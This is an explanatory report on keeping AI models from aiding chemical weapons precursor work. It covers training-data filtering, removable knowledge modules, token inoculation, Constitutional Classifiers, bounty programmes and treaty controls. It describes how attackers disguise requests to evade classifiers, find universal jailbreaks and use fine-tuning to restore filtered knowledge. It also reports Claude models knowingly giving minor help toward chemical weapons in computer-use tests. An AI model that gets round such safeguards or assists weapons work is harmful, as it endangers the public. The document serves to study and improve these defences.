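Protein language models train on the amino acid sequences of proteins rather than on text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein working. Several developers have left viral data out of the training data for these models as a precaution. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by training models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins.

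As its designers hoped, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good on all the others, and the difference grew with model size. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins. But the loss was very uneven across virus families. A single family accounted for about 77.5% of the decline in the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences, and for some other families the predictions about mutations hardly changed.

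Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. That figure leaves out the cost of finding the sequences, but most of the protein sequences are public. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins still closed 63% of the original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations.

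Somewhat encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues also found that leaving out only certain groups of viruses made the models worse mainly at those groups. This suggests that a model needs data from a viral family to become good at it, so controlling access to the data might work better than filtering a model whose weights anyone can download. Precursor chemistry has no equivalent of a viral family that a developer could remove as a unit.

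### A compartment for each subject: GRAM

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed body of knowledge. A company that wanted to offer advanced virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but withhold it from the public would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. Roland, Cubuktepe and their colleagues, most of them at the research company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which aims to get several models with different knowledge from one training run.

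A language model passes text through many layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds to every layer a small extra group of neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment a module was a tenth as wide as the general block. If *G* is the general block, *M₁* to *M₄* are four modules and *x* is what enters the layer, then the output is:

G(x) + m₁M₁(x) + m₂M₂(x) + m₃M₃(x) + m₄M₄(x)

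Each *m* is a switch that is either 1 (module on) or 0 (module off). The general block is always on.

Knowledge gathers in the right module because the researchers control which weights may learn from which text. Let *g* stand for all the general weights and *wᵢ* for the weights of the module for subject *i*. When the model trains on text about subject *i*, the update is, again leaving out the optimiser's details:

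wᵢ ← wᵢ − η∂L/∂wᵢ

g ← g − bη∂L/∂g, where b = 1 with probability p and b = 0 otherwise

The weights of all the other modules do not change. When *b* is 0, the general weights are also frozen. The model still uses its general knowledge to interpret the text, but training updates only the module. Training on general text always updates the general weights. The researchers also occasionally switch on a random module during general text, so that ordinary performance does not depend on which modules are present.

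Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text. In the main experiment, though, *p* was 0.5, so the general weights learned from about half of the dual-use batches. Roland and colleagues treat the choice of *p* as a trade-off. A higher *p* makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but more of the subject leaks into the general weights, which everyone uses.

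After training, the developer can keep or delete each of the four modules independently, which gives 16 possible configurations. Matching all of them by filtering would take a separate training run for each. The main experiments tested six configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four together.

#### What the tests found

The researchers first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic, then on an 800-million-weight model trained on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. This model had four modules, which covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. The researchers scored each version by how much of its training an ordinary model needed to perform equally well. A score of 0.5 on virology means that the model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did halfway through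 its training.

Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as thoroughly as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens restored no more of that knowledge than it did in filtered models. The attack was deliberately modest, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the knowledge.

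A simpler method did nearly as well. It trains a model on filtered data, then attaches a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. But the adapters interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several at once, while the GRAM modules worked together as well as they did alone.

GRAM had a clearer advantage when the labels were incomplete. Real training data is not sorted by subject, so the researchers removed the labels from half of theirs. Filtering treated the unlabelled virology papers as general text, so the model learned from them and scored 0.85 on the forbidden subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise keeps absorbing most of what the model learns from similar text, labelled or not. This may be GRAM's most useful property for a subject with boundaries as unclear as those of precursor chemistry.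 However, the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas in practice the unlabelled documents would tend to be the ambiguous ones.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger GRAM models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the missing subject. In absolute terms, though, they point out that the larger models were still better at the forbidden subjects than the smaller ones. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they attribute an odd virology result at 5 billion weights to poorly chosen settings.

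#### What stands in the way of using it

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will. Commercial models have far more than 5 billion weights, and building GRAM into their training would take considerable work. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a task. Nobody yet knows whether the modules stay separate when a developer fine-tunes the model into an assistant.

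GRAM's protection also depends on where the modules are. Deleting them before publishing a model keeps them from everyone who downloads it. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the research among promising ways to make published models safer. But a company that gives trusted customers access to the modules has to keep the full model on its own computers, and a thief who copied it would get every module.

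### Marking hazardous text instead of removing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), of the AI lab at the South Korean internet company Naver, take the opposite approach in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They argue that a model refuses more accurately when it knows the answer it is supposed to withhold. A model that has learned only to refuse cannot tell a dangerous question from a harmless one that uses the same words, so it refuses both.

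Token inoculation starts with a model that has already finished its training. The researchers train it further on biology papers, placing a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company never inserts the marker once the model is deployed, so the model refuses. In tests, when users typed the marker themselves, the model refused slightly more often.

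On a model with 14 billion weights, this cut the score on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The average score on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP-Bio score to 1.9% but also lowered the average on the other subjects to 47.9%. RMU's results were closer to this method's, at 22.9% and 72.7%. The results varied between models, and on one with 8 billion weights the average on the other subjects fell by nearly 16 points.

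A stricter test used the questions without answer options. The 14-billion-weight model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, but also 30.1% of those from an ordinary virology test. With refusal training alone, it refused 48.2% of the virology questions. The RMU model hardly refused anything and mostly gave wrong answers, but 13.8% of its answers to the hazardous questions still contained usable dangerous detail, compared with 6.9% for token inoculation.

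Lee and colleagues also tested their central claim directly by varying how many of the hazardous answers they taught the models were correct, from 30% to 100%. They found that models with more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

This seems to contradict the case for filtering. O'Brien and his colleagues had already faced a similar argument from researchers who found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. They suggest that exposure to toxic text helps a model avoid general tendencies, such as rudeness or going along with bad requests, which need no special knowledge. Precise scientific facts are different, because a model cannot supply facts it was never trained on. On that view, the findings can both be true, since Lee and colleagues show how to make refusals more accurate,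 and a model that lacks the knowledge depends less on accurate refusals.

The methods differ most when the safeguards fail. Token inoculation relies on the weights staying secret and isn't meant to protect against an attacker who has them. It deliberately trains the model to produce hazardous answers, so a stolen copy would be more dangerous than one that had never learned them. That risk may be acceptable to a company that is confident in its security and wants to refuse fewer virologists, but the method would be a poor choice for a model that anyone can download.

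### Why precursor chemistry is hard to cut out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from subjects other than chemistry. The table shows what each group of researchers tried to remove, suppress or mark.

| Work | Subject of the experiment | Chemistry? | Largest model (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology close to weapons work | No | 6.9 billion |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | No | 1.03 billion |
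| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | No | 3 billion |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code | No | 5 billion |
| Lee and colleagues | Biology close to weapons work, cybersecurity | No | 14 billion |
| Campbell, Herington and White (2023), in *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* | How readily molecules dissolve in fat | Yes | Small predictive models |

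In earlier work, Anthropic also filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Roland and his colleagues describe the result as highly effective, but it covers all four kinds of weapon together, and text about weapons is a much narrower target than text about precursors.

The only entry in the table on chemical data is also the oldest, and it does not concern chatbots. After a 2022 experiment in which drug-discovery software proposed thousands of toxic molecules, Campbell, Herington and White, at the University of Rochester, wanted to let chemists share toxicity data without helping anyone design a poison. Leaving the dangerous molecules out may not be enough, because a good model can extrapolate from the molecules it has seen to those it has not. They proposed keeping the dangerous entries but adding random errors to them, so that a model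 trained on the data would be reliable for harmless molecules and unreliable for dangerous ones.

The researchers tested this on a simple curve, on artificial data and on measurements of how molecules dissolve in fat. Errors in the measured values made predictions in the sensitive region scatter widely, while errors in the descriptions of the molecules pushed those predictions towards the average. Leaving the sensitive data out often worked too, but the researchers couldn't control how much a model could still infer. In the simplest test, it also made predictions less reliable in the harmless region. None of the tests used toxicity data.

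The difficulty they identified applies just as much to language models. Campbell and colleagues note that a group of atoms that makes one molecule toxic may be essential to another that is harmless. The same is true of reactions. A chemist who learns how a class of compounds behaves from examples in dyes, pesticides and medicines can apply that understanding to a compound that was not among the examples. A language model trained on the same literature can make similar inferences, so removing every document that names a particular precursor from its training data would not remove its ability to reason about that precursor.

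O'Brien and his colleagues believe their filtering worked because the knowledge they targeted was precise and came from a small fraction of the training documents. Details specific to a weapon may well fit that description. If they are right, filtering would probably work less well on precursor chemistry, which is general and appears in textbooks, patents, safety data sheets and trade catalogues.

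Developers who filter chemical text have to decide which documents to remove. If they delete only documents about weapons, the model loses some facts about how chemists have used particular substances to do harm, but retains information about making, purifying and handling those substances for lawful purposes. If they also delete the lawful chemistry, pharmacists and process engineers can't get it from the model. A removable module has the same problem, because someone must still decide which documents belong in it.

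In the stand-in experiments, removing one subject damaged neighbouring ones. Removing medicine harmed biology far more than it harmed general knowledge. Lee and colleagues compared a model's internal responses to different questions and found that 43% of ordinary virology questions fell within the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. No one has published a comparable figure for the overlap between precursor questions and ordinary chemistry, and there is little reason to expect it to be lower.

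Narrow filtering of chemical weapons text is still worth doing because it takes few resources, harms few legitimate users, and may deprive a novice of the facts that link a common substance to a weapon. But it does little to limit troubleshooting or the comparison of candidate materials, because both draw on general chemistry. A useful experiment would filter weapons chemistry out of a model, or confine it to a module, and then measure the model's performance in organic synthesis, toxicology and pharmacology. Without such a test, a developer cannot claim that the results for virology carry over to precursors.

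### The censorship objection

A technique that removes knowledge of weapons can remove other knowledge too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally giving censors better tools. The methods work regardless of purpose, and whoever controls the training decides what counts as harmful.

They regard filtering as the deepest form of control, because a model cannot reproduce information missing from its training data unless someone trains it on that information later or includes it in the prompt. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out politically problematic text and compiling lists of forbidden keywords, much as a safety team compiles a blocklist. Developers can also spread the effects of such filtering unintentionally. Western models have given censored answers when users wrote in simplified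 Chinese, because the Chinese government heavily influences the text available in that script.

Filtering may work better for censorship than for removing chemistry. It works best on specific facts that appear in few documents, and an obscure massacre or a banned pamphlet may fit that description better than a precursor does. Filtering currently takes so much computing that only governments and large companies could use it for censorship, and each new version of a model needs its own training run. GRAM could make censorship easier, because its removable modules could let a single run supply a different version for every government that asked.

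Ball and Hackemann themselves give the best reply. They want the research to continue because they think it is necessary to prevent serious harm. They count a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at everyone else's expense. Withholding instructions for a nerve agent does neither, but withholding a large part of industrial chemistry from the public would be harder to defend. This is another reason to keep chemical filters narrow. Their proposed remedies are competition between many models, so that no single developer decides what people can find out, and audits that let outsiders check how a model has been shaped.

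Audits would require more openness than developers now offer. O'Brien and his colleagues found that none of the companies that said they filtered their training data gave precise details of what they had removed, how, or how much. Publishing all the deleted documents, however, would give attackers a convenient collection of dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* released its code and models but not the deleted text. A developer could do the same and let an independent auditor inspect the deleted text in confidence, to check whether a filter described as a defence against weapons had also removed political content.

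## Screening questions and answers while the model is in use

A training-data filter narrow enough to keep the model useful to pharmacists and process engineers leaves most precursor chemistry in the model. For each request, the developer must then decide whether the model may use that knowledge, with a few seconds to decide and usually no evidence beyond the conversation.

### One request through the layers

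A chemist at a dye factory might ask why an intermediate keeps coming out discoloured, and attach the batch record. One safeguard, refusal training, is built into the model. Developers fine-tune the model on dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, and reward it for responses that human raters prefer. The model processes the whole conversation and can give partial help, for example by naming the usual causes of discolouration without writing out a purification procedure, but it cannot check that the factory exists.

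Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a user may still extract it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the model's safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that effective jailbreaks against refusal training are widely known for most current models. Developers who want stronger protection add classifiers outside the model.

An input classifier examines the request before the model begins to answer. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Fable 5's checks cover not only the user's latest message but also files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services. The chemist's batch record could therefore trigger a block even if his question would not. However, an input classifier cannot take the model's reply into account, and a vague question can lead to either a general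 explanation or a detailed procedure.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. Anthropic's original version checked only the answer, so it could miss a harmful reply whose meaning depended on the question. Screening also doesn't reveal what the user does with the advice or what they have asked another company's assistant.

If no classifier raises an alarm, the chemist gets his answer. If one does, the developer can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. Blocked biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 normally go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and Opus 5 keeps answering until the user switches back. If the user has turned off this automatic switch, the conversation pauses instead. Companies that use the model through Anthropic's API get no substitute answer unless they have set one up.

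A false alarm does less harm when a weaker model answers instead, since the dye chemist probably still gets a useful reply. But Opus 5 has its own filters, which may block the same request again.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists an experimental response called tar pitting, in which the system secretly responds slowly or gives poor answers to a user suspected of misuse. The Forum warns that this could badly mislead legitimate users. This risk is serious in chemistry, because a chemist who trusts a deliberately wrong answer about a reaction could be hurt.

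### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language about what the assistant may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

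An AI model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, some permitted and some forbidden. Anthropic's researchers also create altered versions of these samples, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in different forms (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). They add many harmless requests and answers to reduce false alarms, then train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs.

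This method lets the company change its policy without collecting real requests from would-be attackers. Engineers edit a rule, generate new samples and retrain the classifier. But someone still has to write a rule that separates requests to block from requests to allow. That is fairly easy for Schedule 1 chemicals, because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines them. A rule about an ordinary industrial intermediate would have to refer to quantity or purpose, and users often mention neither.

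### The 2025 results and the newest version

In Anthropic's tests of its first generation of classifiers, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without them and 4.4% against a model with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also required 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the extra computing and the refusals limited how widely Anthropic could use the system.

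Further testing showed that attackers could make a question or an answer look harmless to a classifier that read it in isolation. These disguises often made the model less capable. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two attacks, because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduced the model's capability less.

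Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust than the earlier pair of classifiers but used about 50% more compute. To reduce this, they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier can be oversensitive because it only passes suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier and doesn't block anything itself.

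In the newest version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model already computes as it works. For each token *t*, the probe calculates a score:

z(t) = W·ψ(t) + b

Here ψ(t) is the list of the model's internal values at that token, and *W* and *b* are weights learned in training. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word does not raise an alarm. If the average passes a threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

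final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe requires almost no extra computation. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of this traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of it.

For each design, paid testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

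| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and well supported, but the evidence that the newest design is also the most robust is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail, though they sent it far fewer queries than the oldest design. If it were no stronger than the oldest, they would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The payment rules and questions also changed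 between rounds of testing. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the two-stage design, but they needed automated tools and much effort.

The new design accounts for only part of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. When the researchers ran the older design with stricter limits on false alarms, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

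### Why nearly all alarms are false

A refusal rate well below 1% sounds negligible, but harmful requests are far rarer still. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests, of which 10 seek help with a weapon. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, roughly the performance of the 2025 system. The expected results are:

true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

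false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

share of alarms that are true: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 50,000) ≈ 0.02%

Only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. Perfect detection would barely change this, because it would add only half a real alarm on average. Reducing false alarms would help much more. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 530 would be real.

The figure of 10 harmful requests is invented. Nobody knows the true number, but it is not zero. According to Anthropic's September account of misuse, as reported by the American news outlet WDBO (2026), someone asked Claude for help making a virus more harmful.

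Automatic blocking can make sense even when so few alarms are real. A block only briefly annoys most users, and a developer may accept 50,000 mistaken blocks to stop nine or ten requests that might contribute to a pandemic. Blocking is harder to defend for chemical precursors, because a chemical attack would do less damage and far more people have lawful reasons to ask. A single alarm is also much too weak a reason to close someone's account or report them to the police.

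Human review of every alarm is even harder to justify at this scale. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, 50,000 alarms would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to find fewer than ten harmful requests. The reviewer would also have little more information than the classifier had. People can review only a small selection of alarms, so another program has to choose which ones.

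Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan included slower, more powerful classifiers that would search past conversations for jailbreaks. By February 2026 the company had made this a lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough".

### The wider net around Fable 5

The dual-use biology filters that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 in June 2026 also catch a good deal of chemistry. According to the help page, they affect drug and molecular design, which drug chemists do every day, and toxicology, which a factory safety officer needs to decide how workers should handle a precursor.

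The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the launch classifiers left more than 95% of sessions unaffected, so they could still have interrupted nearly one session in 20. The difference between this and the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 is large enough to suggest that Fable 5's filters catch much more, although the two figures are not directly comparable. The Sonnet 4.5 figure counts queries rather than sessions, and Fable 5's filters also cover cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model.

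Part of that width was a deliberate safety margin. Besides harmful and dual-use requests, Anthropic chose to block many that were very likely harmless but resembled dual-use ones. Such a margin makes disguised requests less likely to get through, but it also denies answers to people whose innocent questions fall inside it.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin by rewriting the classifier's constitution. Staff described permitted uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research requests. This revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Dual-use requests remained off limits, and Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same exchanges.

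### What false alarms cost chemists and biologists

An 85% reduction in interruptions is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the launch version interrupted 40 of every 100 biology conversations, six would still be interrupted. If it interrupted nearly all of them, about 15 would be. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the starting rate, and its tests mixed everyday health questions with professional research.

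An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. Most people who ask for recipes or computer code never trigger a chemical filter. Suppose chemists and biologists send 1% of an assistant's requests and receive all the refusals. With an overall refusal rate of 0.05%, the assistant would refuse 5% of their requests. The 1% is an assumption, but refusals are probably concentrated among scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, though they did not publish the rates.

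After a false alarm, a user who switches back to Fable 5 may trigger the filter again, because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, which it says helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It also says false alarms are rarer in the categories where it charges this way. A toxicologist whose harmless question triggers the filter still pays for the refusal, and pays separately for the weaker model's answer.

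These figures count interruptions but do not measure how many hours researchers lose, how often they abandon a task or how much worse the substitute answers are. A developer could measure these effects by giving working chemists the same lawful tasks with and without the filters, then comparing the time they take and the quality of their results. Until someone does, neither critics nor defenders of the broad filters can reliably estimate how much the filters hinder science.

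### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also screens in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first classifier decides only whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second, which uses more computation, examines those that do. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of an attempted jailbreak. OpenAI's approach has the advantage that a topic is easier to define than an intention, but its second classifier has to examine every conversation about biology, including students' homework questions. This takes more computation but need not lead to more refusals, because the first stage blocks nothing. The approach may work less well for precursors, since chemistry also comes up in conversations about cleaning, cooking, farming and medicine.

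Less is public about Google's filters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's 2025 survey found that every member's safety framework listed refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some listed custom-trained classifiers or monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. The Forum noted that the frameworks did not specify which techniques suit biological risks, and it did not rank the techniques by effectiveness.

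Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this screening, but that does not prove that its filters are better. An outside laboratory could compare the companies' assistants by sending each the same harmless chemistry questions and the same prohibited ones.

### How often attackers get through, and how long repairs take

Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks before attackers do. Through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, it offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for one that works on only some of the test questions. An average of more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026.

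Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks because it expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model's answers unreliable, would be of little use to them. Anthropic admits that it might be wrong, since someone could conceivably get a full plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for the classifiers it had introduced in May 2025. Contractors who search criminal forums had not found one either, though Anthropic concedes that they may not have reached the right places. This record was better than Anthropic's earlier prediction that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

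However, the forecast covered only public jailbreaks, and bounty hunters and other testers found several privately. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but the fixes took longer than it had hoped, and it did not publish how long. Slow fixes matter because an attacker may find the same weakness independently and has no reason to report it. Anthropic says that most of the jailbreaks seemed to weaken the model's answers, though it describes its testing of this as limited. It adds that many exploited overlapping faults, so fixing one may also stop others.

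All eight questions in the bounty programme that Anthropic described in February were about biology, so the programme provides little direct evidence of how well the classifiers restrict access to chemical knowledge. Adding a few chemistry questions would be an inexpensive improvement.

### When the classifiers are not running

A classifier can block harmful content only in the traffic that passes through it. The February report described regular tests in which Anthropic sent identical prompts through several cloud services to check that each blocked the same content. The report did not cover the platforms on which paid contractors rate and test the company's models.

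The Next Web reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no alerts. Anthropic has acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the contracting firms.

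Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

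Sonnet 5 made human review workable by reducing 133 million exchanges to a number that a few people could read in days. The review's reliability depends on the model, because staff could not find misuse that it had failed to flag. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

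In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, a stronger model, without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

### Chemical weapons help in computer-use tests

Most of this screening concerns conversation, but assistants increasingly engage in computer use, which means operating software for the user by opening files, filling in forms and searching websites. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in computer-use settings and found both more susceptible to harmful misuse in some of these settings, including instances of "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward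 chemical weapon development". The finding comes from Anthropic's sabotage report of February 2026, which rated the overall risk it examined as low but not negligible.

The word "knowingly" suggests that the models had enough information to recognise the purpose and helped anyway, so the failure came from their learned refusals, not from a cleverly disguised request. A model that refuses to explain something in a chat may still carry out a small piece of the same work on a computer. The help was minor, and the finding is not an estimate of uplift and does not show whether a classifier would have stopped the models.

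An assistant's actions may be harder for classifiers to judge than its written answers. Purchasing departments compare suppliers' prices for industrial chemicals every day, and an assistant doing the same opens only ordinary product listings. If the user explained the purpose at the start of a long task, a classifier would have to connect that explanation with a harmless-looking action many steps later.

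## How treaties and laws limit precursors by quantity, purpose and buyer

A company that sells a precursor usually knows more about its customer than an AI developer knows about a user. The order gives an amount and a delivery address, and the seller can ask for proof of identity before shipping. Governments have based their precursor controls on this information.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member states, is the broadest of these controls. It bans chemical weapons but allows the lawful chemical industry to operate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance by collecting declarations from governments and inspecting chemical plants.

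### The three schedules

The Convention has three lists, called schedules, of the toxic chemicals and precursors that most need checking. Under the criteria in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical's schedule depends on the risk it poses, weighed against its lawful uses.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, close chemical relatives with similar properties, and precursors used in the last stage of making such chemicals. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no lawful use. Schedule 2 chemicals also pose a significant risk, but industry uses them in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large commercial quantities, even if armies have used them as weapons. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers now need large amounts of it to make plastics.

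The Convention's Verification Annex sets the amounts above which a government must declare a site to the OPCW.

| Category | Lawful use | Amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | More than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals; any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons |
| Schedule 2 | Moderate | More than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
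| Schedule 3 | Large | More than 30 tonnes a year |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Very large | More than 200 tonnes a year in total, with a lower threshold for some |

The Schedule 3 threshold is 300,000 times the 100-gram threshold in Schedule 1. Differences in toxicity explain part of that gap, and the scale of production is another reason. If plants had to declare every 100 grams of a chemical that industry makes in thousands of tonnes, the OPCW would receive a huge number of declarations and learn very little from them.

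The Convention limits quantities only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A laboratory that makes more than 100 grams a year for research or medicine needs its government's approval and may not exceed 10 kilograms, and no country may hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. The Convention doesn't cap production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for lawful purposes, but it requires companies to report their activities through their governments.

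Some of this reporting happens in advance. In Britain, every site that will produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must declare it, according to *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), guidance from UKNA, the UK's national authority for the Convention. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, which is for Indian companies, explains that for Schedule 2 chemicals, sites must count what they process and consume as well as what they produce. Sites later report what they did, so inspectors can compare it with the plan.

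The Convention also restricts who may buy. Members may not export Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside the treaty. The same ban applies to Schedule 2 chemicals, with minor exceptions such as very dilute mixtures. Before exporting a Schedule 3 chemical to such a country, a member must obtain a certificate from the recipient's government. The certificate lists the end users, quantities and intended uses, and the recipient promises not to pass the chemical on.

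### The general purpose criterion

The schedules determine what governments must declare, but not what is illegal. According to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". That definition is in Article II, and lawyers call the principle behind it the general purpose criterion.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

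The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon has to include purpose because its definition of a precursor is so broad. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace safety department, quotes the latter as any reactant that takes part at any stage in the production of a toxic chemical. That covers many of the chemicals industry uses, so without the exception for lawful purposes, the treaty would ban much of the chemical industry.

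A stated purpose alone would be easy to fake. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation by India's national authority for the Convention, describes the test of types and quantities as an objective check on claims about intent. Suppose a dye factory says it keeps a precursor for making dye. A two-month supply at its normal rate of production would support that claim, but a 20-year supply would need an explanation.

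A chemical can therefore be a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited use, even if it is unlisted or the amount is far below any threshold. But a factory may lawfully hold hundreds of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical.

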